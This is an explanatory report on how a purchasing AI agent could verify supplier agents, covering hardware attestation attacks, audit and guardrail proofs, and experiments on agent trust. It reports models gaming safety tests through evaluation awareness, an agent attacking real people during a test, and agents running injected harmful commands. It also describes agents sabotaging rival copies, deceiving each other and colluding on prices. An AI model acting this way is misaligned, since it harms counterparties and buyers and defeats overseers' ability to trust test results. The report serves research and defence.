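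The manufacturers' position is easier to defend when a customer wants to keep data secret from a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to lose. It is much weaker between trading agents, because the wholesaler wants to pass the check and, if it owns the server, can open the case at any time.

Attacks on machines with the current type of memory became cheaper in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that defeats protections on both Intel and AMD machines. On Intel's TDX, it let an attacker-controlled virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker has to control the server's software and briefly visit the machine once. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first such attack to tamper with an up-to-date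 TDX system, since earlier ones could only read data.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can forge valid reports. A locked data centre doesn't stop an attacker who controls the software that runs the virtual machines. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with new firmware, so the buyer's agent should check the firmware version in the report. On chips already in use, new firmware can't prevent the 2025 physical attacks.

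A genuine report can also mislead if it comes from the wrong machine. In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines the report with an encrypted connection. A client could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected several products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

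Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to the October 2026 Tom's Hardware report *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This doesn't remove these problems, because both TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX.

### Vouching for the data centre

Because the physical attacks require access to the machine, one defence is to establish where it is. A standard TDX report doesn't include the machine's location, so a report from Google's data centre can look identical to one from somebody's basement.

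*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from a second security component, a TPM, whose certificate the cloud provider issues. The combined evidence ties the protected program to a particular machine in that provider's data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's reports already include a signature from the cloud company. Intel has designed a similar signed statement, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any hosting company confirm that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it weren't available when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm which provider holds a machine, but they have to do this for every processor.

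Another defense is to admit only known hosts. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks require further permission before accepting a new machine as trusted. According to the same forum post, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already had such controls or added them.

A list of known hosts doesn't help with a supplier the buyer has never met. The cloud company's signature is more useful, because the buyer only needs to recognise the cloud company. To carry out a physical attack, a dishonest wholesaler that rents a server from Amazon or Microsoft would have to get past armed guards or bribe a technician, which makes little sense for a $3,600 deposit. The signature doesn't protect against the cloud company itself or a government that can compel it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering with servers during delivery. These risks matter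 more for very valuable secrets than for a hardware order.

### What knowing the program could buy

If attestation works, the buyer's agent knows which program it is dealing with before it commits to anything. Game theory suggests this could be very valuable. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that players who can read each other's programs can cooperate even if they meet only once and no court can punish cheating.

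Suppose the buyer and the supplier each decide, at the same time, whether to keep a deal or cheat. If both keep it, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each side gains more by cheating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so if both are selfish, they both cheat and end up with 1 each.

In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Consider this one:

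*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, cheat.*

If both players submit it, the texts match and each gains 3. A player who submits anything else will be cheated and can gain at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. He also proved more generally that programs can reach any feasible division of gains that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 in this game.

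Attestation could let an agent check whether another agent runs an identical program by comparing measurements of the two. With language models, however, matching weights are not enough. The hash of the weights is the same whether an operator instructs the model to honour every order it accepts or to take deposits and stop replying. The comparison therefore has to include the prompt, the tools and the surrounding code. But a buyer and a seller would then fail it, because they need different prompts to do their jobs.

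The buyer's program could accept any agent whose prompt is on an approved list, instead of only an exact copy of itself. But then somebody has to predict how the model will behave under each prompt, which is much harder than comparing texts. The predictions would also have to cover whatever the agent reads later, including instructions that a third party has planted.

Randomness is a smaller problem than it seems. If two identical agents each keep the deal with probability p, independently of each other, each can expect to gain

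3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

At p = 0.9 this is 2.89, almost as good as certain cooperation and far better than the 1 a player gets by switching programs. The calculation no longer holds if an attacker can choose when an agent fails.

Tennenholtz's programs are also final once the players have submitted them. But the wholesaler can load an honest program, let the buyer's agent verify it, collect the deposit and then switch the server off. The report shows what the server loaded, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep the server running.

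The result applies better to the ordinary code around a model, because that code follows the same rules whatever the prompt says. Omega, for example, checks each tool call outside the model and can limit how often an agent uses a tool. An attested program could hold the buyer's deposit and return it if no delivery confirmation arrives by a set date. The buyer's agent could rely on that rule without predicting the model's behaviour, as long as the wholesaler can't withdraw the deposit by other means and a server failure can't block the refund.

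## Judging claims that an agent has passed safety tests

A wholesaler might also advertise that its agent has passed safety tests, but published evidence for such claims is scarce. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

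| Published by December 31, 2025 | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation of the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Bug bounty or procedure for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

The Index covers only public information, so an agent with an empty entry may still have been tested. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave a substantive reply. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. A wholesaler would probably build its sales agent on a business platform, but the agent itself would not appear in the Index, which leaves out specialised agents.

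These figures are almost a year old, but no newer edition seems to have appeared. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), from October, still cites this one. Disclosure about the underlying models may be getting worse. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the average score has fallen on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates model developers on what they publish.

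### Questions to ask about a result

If the wholesaler does present a test result, its value depends on details that a one-line claim leaves out.

- Who ran the test? A developer knows its own product best but wants it to pass. Outside testers can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that one outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.
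- Which version did the tester examine? Developers often update a model without changing its name, so the result should contain a version number or, better, a hash of the weights.
- Which tools and prompt did the agent have? A model that had no payment tool during the test had no chance to misuse one. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who read only a model's documentation may get false assurance, because an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies.
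- When was the test? The buyer's agent can compare the date with later updates and incident reports.
- Is the agent that is answering now the one that the tester examined?

Companies that say their agents have passed safety tests often give few details about the tests. For example, HubSpot's Breeze platform lets companies build agents. HubSpot names the firm that tested the platform's defences against intruders, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test.

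A signed report can state who tested the agent, which version they tested, how and when. But a wholesaler could submit a careful agent for testing and put a different one online, and the report would look the same.

### Tying a result to the running model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step design that uses a TEE to connect a test result to the model that later answers users. The design also handles a conflict between developers, who want to keep their weights secret, and auditors, who want to keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

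1. Prepare the model. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to a TEE, which makes a smaller, quantised version. The TEE hashes both and publishes a signed statement that the small model came from the large one. Developers can skip this step if the full model fits in the TEE that will run the audit.
2. Run the audit. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions beforehand. A fresh TEE then proves which program it has started, and the developer and auditor each send it their encrypted material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single score. It signs a statement containing that score and the hashes of the model, test code and questions, then publishes the statement in a public log.
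3. Serve the model. Another TEE fetches the statement from the log, hashes the model that the developer has loaded, and stops if the two hashes differ. Every reply comes with a signed statement that ties together the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the reply.

If the developer fine-tunes the model after the audit, even slightly, the model's hash changes and the trusted execution environment (TEE) will not serve it. If a tested model gives a harmful reply, the user can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

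Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. ToxicChat contains real users' messages to a chatbot, including some attempts to get toxic answers. The third benchmark tested summarisation.

| | 4-bit model in the TEE | 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU |
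|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Summary quality (BERTScore) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and would take almost two minutes to produce a 200-token reply. Most of the cost difference came from using an ordinary processor, which cost about 22 times as much as the GPU even without the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. The audit is a one-off expense, so the cost of serving every later reply matters more.

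The design would let a developer audit the quantised model and serve the full one, on the grounds that the quantised model is a valid approximation. The toxicity figures support this, but the two models' MMLU scores differ by more than seven percentage points.

For the purchasing agent, the bigger gap is that the audit statement identifies a model and a test, but not the sales agent built on that model, with its prompt and tools. A system such as Omega, which also hashes the prompt and tools, could help close this gap. The buyer also has to know whether the test is relevant. MMLU measures academic knowledge, so even a genuine, verifiable high score would be almost useless for judging a supplier. An attacker who can forge a TEE's report can also make a score appear to belong to a model that didn't earn it.

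### Proving that a guardrail ran

The wholesaler might advertise a guardrail instead of a test result. A guardrail is a separate program that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. An operator could advertise one and then switch it off to save time. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets users check whether the guardrail ran while keeping the operator's prompt private (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

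The operator starts a TEE with a wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The source code of both is public, and the TEE measures them as they load. The operator then adds its own agent, which nobody else can see. Everything that the agent receives or sends has to pass through the wrapper. For each incoming message x and reply r, the wrapper calculates

d = Hash(x, r)

The TEE signs a report that contains d and the wrapper's measurement, m. The buyer's agent checks the signature, computes m from the published source code and d from the messages it sent and received, and compares both with the values in the report.

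The team simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the reply in 100. Verification failed in all 210 trials, because m no longer matched, the signature was invalid, or d no longer matched. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but the tests didn't include attacks on the hardware.

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.1. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can talk to strangers on messaging services for its owner. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model, labels messages as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

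The system added 34% to response times on average. With the Llama Guard test data, for example, writing a reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Creating the signed report took 0.1 seconds and verifying it took 0.005 seconds. Hosting cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because everything has to fit in the TEE's memory, which requires a larger machine. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a company selling servers can easily afford.

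In these tests, the wrapper sent each message to OpenRouter rather than running Llama Guard itself. OpenRouter is the marketplace where Parikh found an endpoint serving the wrong model. So the proof shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from OpenRouter, but not which model weights produced it. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such services.

### What the guardrail still lets through

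Even when a guardrail runs exactly as advertised, it makes mistakes. In the tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe messages and passed 89% of safe ones. Suppose that 10% of an agent's answers are unsafe and the guardrail makes mistakes at the same rates. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are unsafe, and the guardrail lets 46 of those through. It also passes 801 of the 900 safe answers. The share of unsafe answers among those that reach the buyer is

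46 / (46 + 801) = 5.4%

In this example, the guardrail roughly halves the share of unsafe answers, but it also blocks 99 safe answers, nearly twice the number of unsafe ones it catches. The share that remains depends on the share before screening. It would fall from 1% to about 0.5% for one agent, but only from 50% to 34% for another. The proof doesn't include the share before screening, so the buyer can't work out how many unsafe answers to expect.

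Loki correctly identified 81% of false claims but only 61% of true ones. It also wouldn't help much with the overnight offer, because a web search is unlikely to reveal whether a wholesaler has ten servers in its warehouse.

These error rates don't account for an operator who tries to deceive the guardrail. The guardrail's code has to be public, so a dishonest operator can study it and look for ways to jailbreak it into passing content it should block. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its users. The TEE also doesn't measure the operator's agent, so if the wrapper has a flaw, that agent might run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest preventing this by letting operators add only prompts, not programs.

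Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as a guarantee of safety. They recommend accepting it only for guardrails judged to be best practice based on research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break them.

### Why a genuine pass may not predict conduct

A correct test result can reveal little about how the agent will treat a buyer, for example because the model has changed since the test. If the wholesaler fine-tunes the model on its sales conversations, the new weights may be more or less safe than the old ones. The method in Attestable Audits would detect the change, but an ordinary test report would still name the same model. The operator can repeat the test after every update, which becomes expensive if updates are frequent.

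The software around the model can also differ from what was tested. On HubSpot's platform, an agent's actions need a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A buyer whose sales agent runs overnight without approval would learn little from a test with approvals switched on. Staufer and colleagues point out that nobody can easily test the whole system, because the platform provider can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

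Many tests are also too narrow. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives limited coverage and unrepresentative examples as two reasons test results may not correlate well with behaviour after release. Long tasks are especially hard to cover. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each permitted can still lead to a harmful outcome together. Similarly, a sales agent could pass a test of single messages but mislead a buyer over a whole negotiation.

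### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI's third reason is that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. An agent certified as having passed a test may therefore behave worse with a real counterpart.

Developers can partly measure the problem. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal states during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed. Readers can't correct the test results for this effect without knowing its size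 and direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much an agent's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In an environment where it could cheat on its task, Claude Fable 5.2 normally cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when a sentence in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison, and calls the findings very tentative.

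*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports similar evidence from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal features linked to suspicion of fake content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often, so its recognition of tests had apparently been making its results look better.

Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this in all six models they studied when they compared how the models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true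 purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

Together, these studies suggest that a test result can be too favourable or too harsh, depending on what the model thinks the test is about. The main risk with a sales agent's certificate is probably that it is too favourable, because the agent can easily tell when it is being tested for fraud or broken promises.

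Bad results should be taken seriously even when the model suspected a test. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also attacked in many cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The team advises testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of failure, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations.

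Testers may not be able to tell why newer models do better on safety tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement after Mythos 5. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

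Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

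The problem also affects agents built on Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recognise safety tests. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

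One response is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's simulation method starts from real conversations with an earlier model, with personal details removed, and uses them to predict how a new model will behave. A test built this way gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but whoever runs it needs many real conversations.

### What imperfect results are still worth

A test result can be useful even if it predicts an agent's conduct poorly, because careless operators are less likely to have one. Suppose that half of 200 operators are careful, and that 60 of the careful ones and 15 of the careless ones can show a result from an outside tester. Then 60 of the 75 operators with a result are careful, or 80%, compared with 50% of all operators. A result is evidence of care whenever careful operators are more likely than careless ones to arrange a test.

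There is also evidence that some tests measure real differences. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, although the testers eventually bypassed every system's protection. Some companies' systems also resisted better than others'. When OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in use, improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production.

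The main weakness of this argument is that operators respond to what buyers reward. If a certificate wins orders, careless suppliers will look for the easiest one to get. In the example, if 45 careless suppliers had a certificate instead of 15, the probability that a certified supplier is careful would be only 57%. A proof that a guardrail ran is an especially weak sign of care, because a fraudster can afford $140 a month.

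Certificates are therefore more informative when the test is hard to pass without real work and the result includes a score and a method. Even then, a good jailbreak-resistance result would mainly reassure the buyer that a third party can't easily hijack the supplier's agent, but it wouldn't show that the supplier intends to deliver.

### Who could certify agents

Developers have the best evidence and already publish system cards. OpenAI points out that outside evaluators usually can't see how people use a model, because those conversations are private. The drawback is that a developer would be certifying its own product.

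Government institutes are more independent. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading AI systems before and after release. A wholesaler's sales agent is not a leading system, so AISI's results would at most cover the model it runs on. Governments may also keep their methods secret, in which case a buyer couldn't judge what a pass means. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it.

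Non-profit organisations and commercial auditors could test many more agents, but they depend on the companies they examine for access and often for payment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, are unusually open about this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers can know this only because METR disclosed the terms. METR expects different terms in future.

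An auditor has a reason to soften its criticism if it can be vetoed, and to set easy tests if it needs repeat customers. Automated audits inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would prevent anyone from altering a score afterwards, but they wouldn't remove the pressure on whoever chooses the questions. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a regulator has to agree to the test, which may help if the regulator has enough expertise.

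The certification schemes that Staufer and colleagues found in wide use cover companies and their systems more than the conduct of individual agents. Of the 30 agents they examined, 25 had at least one such standard documented. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. ISO 27001 covers the management of information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. FedRAMP clears cloud services for use by US government agencies.

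Certificates for agents' behaviour may have appeared since the Index closed at the end of 2025, but Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail are research prototypes, and standards that a certifier could test agents against are at an early stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2026 report by China's cybersecurity standards committee on how to standardise agent safety. For now, the buyer's agent is more likely to receive a link to a system card or a security certificate than a test result it can verify itself.

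## How current AI agents treat agents they cannot verify

Few counterparts can show the buyer's agent a credential it can check. How the agent treats the rest depends a lot on how readily its underlying model trusts other agents, and experiments suggest that many models trust too readily.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install a harmful program on the computer they were using. Seventeen models ran the install command at least once when it was directly in the prompt, and 15 did when it was hidden in a document they looked up. In the third test, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the computer. All 18 models ran the command when another agent asked, including Meta's Llama 4, which had refused in both other tests.

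The models were four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions), Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, three Gemini models, and nine from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A model counted as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded, although the most effective wording worked on every model when it came from another agent. The second agent also had more reason to obey than the buyer's agent would have with a stranger, because both agents belonged to one system and the second agent's only job was to carry out the first one's instructions.

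Giving models narrower tools offered some protection. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections, and none ran the harmful command when another agent passed it on. All three ran it when they had a more flexible tool.

None of the 18 models is newer than July 2025. Evidence on newer models comes from different experiments, which mostly test whether agents believe each other, not whether they run harmful commands.

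### Taking another agent's word

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals, with models including Claude Opus 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Agents sometimes repeated another agent's calculation, but the study found no case of an agent opening a document or querying a source again to check a factual claim. One agent accepted website text quoted by another and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without visiting any of the sites.

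Each agent had private files that the others couldn't open, so some claims were probably impossible to check. The team also relied partly on automated labelling and may have missed some cases. The results show which failures occur, but not how often they occur in each model.

Agents often noticed contradictions but handled them badly. A shopping agent saw that a merchant promised new stock in 18 days while the warehouse list showed units available, and it gave up on the purchase. An escrow agent recorded conflicting tracking numbers and held the money indefinitely when it should have refunded it. Buyers' agents also routinely told sellers their private spending rules, which would be costly for a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit.

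Verification happened only where the protocol required it, for example through an automatic comparison of two results. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives agents a mix of genuine and false credentials and counts how many they check. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides some related evidence from a live test in February 2026, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and chat access.

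One researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash compared the account IDs and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave him administrator access. Ash could have exposed him by comparing the account IDs again, but it relied on his display name and the tone of his messages.

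That impostor was human, but compromised agents can also pass attacks on to other agents. Another researcher persuaded Ash to keep a "constitution" in a file that outsiders could edit, and malicious instructions later appeared in it. The logs of that case include six manipulative emails from Ash to another agent. In another case, two agents exchanged technical instructions and tried them without any sign of caution. The advice was harmless and solved their problem.

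Open platforms give agents many more chances to mislead each other. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. DavidTKeane's dataset *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset* contains about 3,080 findings on prompt injection there, but that count doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions. Well-documented cases of one agent deceiving another on an open platform are hard to find, perhaps partly because a deceived agent has no reason to report anything.

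When a credential is available, the part of the agent that checks it also matters. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), agents passed each other signed lists of task requirements. During attacks, violations were about 20 percentage points more common when a language model made the final check than when a fixed program did, and the model cost just as much to run. Operators should therefore use conventional software for this check.

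A signed claim can still be false, so *PCM* (2026) proposes that messages include evidence recorded by someone other than the sender. For example, an agent that asks for a $120 refund and says a named person approved it would have to attach a record of that approval.

### Believing liars and ignoring witnesses

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured how well Claude models cope with an unreliable source. In each run, a listening agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and knows only what four scripted scouts report. One scout lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts say.

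As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. For comparison, Anthropic calculated the results of two simple strategies, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

A second experiment tested whether agents listen to an agent that knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents have to choose between suppliers A and B. All four know three points in favour of A and one in favour of B, and each also knows one more point in favour of B that the others don't. A looks better to each agent alone, by three points to two, but together they know five points in favour of B. They will choose B only if they share their private points and give them enough weight.

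Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, with scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed to combine it in groups.

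Anthropic concludes that simply raising or lowering an agent's trust in others reduces one kind of error and increases the other. An agent that always sides with the majority would do well against the lying scout, because three honest scouts outnumber the liar, but in the group discussion it would reject the one agent with the decisive fact. An agent that believes every report would accept that fact but would also believe the lying scout.

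An agent could do better by asking why no other source supports a claim. Other scouts have seen the road that the liar describes, and they contradict the liar. In the group discussion, nobody contradicts the private fact because nobody else knows it. The source's interests also matter. Nobody contradicts the wholesaler's agent when it says the offer ends within the hour, but the wholesaler gains if the buyer hurries. Anthropic compares this to how courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but still hear a lone witness.

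Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at both tasks. But no agent in the group discussions had a reason to lie, and a real negotiation can include both a liar and an honest agent with information no one else has.

Models adjust their trust when they can observe how a counterpart behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous counterparts and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. That should help the buyer's agent with a regular supplier, but not with a stranger who behaves perfectly until the deposit arrives. Gemini 3 also cooperated more with counterparts that had a bad reputation if they displayed cooperative emotions, which are easy to fake.

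### Taking a rival for a saboteur

Agents can also assume hostility where there is none. Anthropic put three copies of one model to work on the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

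Anthropic ran this 120 times per model for up to four hours each:

| Model | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, by truce or otherwise |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs |

The agents that made peace had usually realized that the others were following conflicting instructions. They explained their own task, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. More capable agents weren't always less aggressive. The Mythos models, for example, often locked the others out before negotiating.

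A truce can also leave a principal worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. A purchasing agent could similarly concede its company's money to end a dispute.

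*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withheld information from other agents even when there was no conflict and they lost nothing by helping. It examined 8,807 of the agents' private notes and found that the weaker performers often treated information as something to bargain with. They had understood the task, so clearer instructions about the rules alone might not have changed their behaviour.

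### Cooperating at the customer's expense

AI agents that sell goods can cooperate in ways that raise prices for buyers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list of offers and matched each other's prices to the penny.

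Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this depends on the sellers using the same model. Four agents set prices for 200 rounds without being able to communicate. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The result is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under normal competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single monopolist would. In this market, profit per seller per round was about 0.08 under competition and about 0.20 under monopoly.

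Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.79, so each earned about 0.18, more than twice the competitive profit. Copies of a small Gemini model reached 0.72 and copies of a DeepSeek model 0.24. Copies of GPT-5 nano gained nothing, but only because they kept raising prices above what a monopolist would charge. Lee used each developer's cheapest models with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

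On average, markets that mixed models were about as collusive as markets where every seller was a copy of the same model. Adding Gemini tended to raise collusion because it opened with high prices that the others could follow. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly found that combining a larger and a smaller model did little to prevent collusion, because the smaller one could follow the larger one's prices.

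But whether agents collude depends on the setup. Shekkizhar and colleagues also ran markets, and no model colluded there unless a prompt encouraged it. With such a prompt, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. Lee also describes an earlier experiment in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a ban in the agents' prompts did not.

Identity checks wouldn't reveal any of this. If the buyer's agent asked four wholesalers for quotes, all four wholesalers' agents could be genuine, authorised and honest about their models. Their quotes could still be similar because the agents had settled on a high price without exchanging messages.

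### Whether to trust a copy of the same model

If the buyer's agent learned that the supplier's agent ran the same model, it might expect the other agent to make the same choices. That expectation could affect what it does in the game from the discussion of attestation, where each side gains 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both cheat, but a lone cheater gains 5.

Suppose the buyer's agent expects that, if it decides to cheat, the other agent will make the same decision with probability b and otherwise keep the deal. Cheating is then worth

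b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

Keeping the deal is worth 3, so cheating has no advantage once b reaches one half. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a general theory of cooperation between similar agents. Philosophers disagree about the reasoning behind it. Some argue that the buyer would still gain by cheating, whatever the supplier decided, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

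Kundu and colleagues then gave nine models a similar choice, with a score showing how much the other player resembled them. Without a score, all but one cheated almost every time. As the score rose, six models went from always cheating to always cooperating, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always cheated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and less at higher scores. Each result comes from only ten answers, so small differences mean little.

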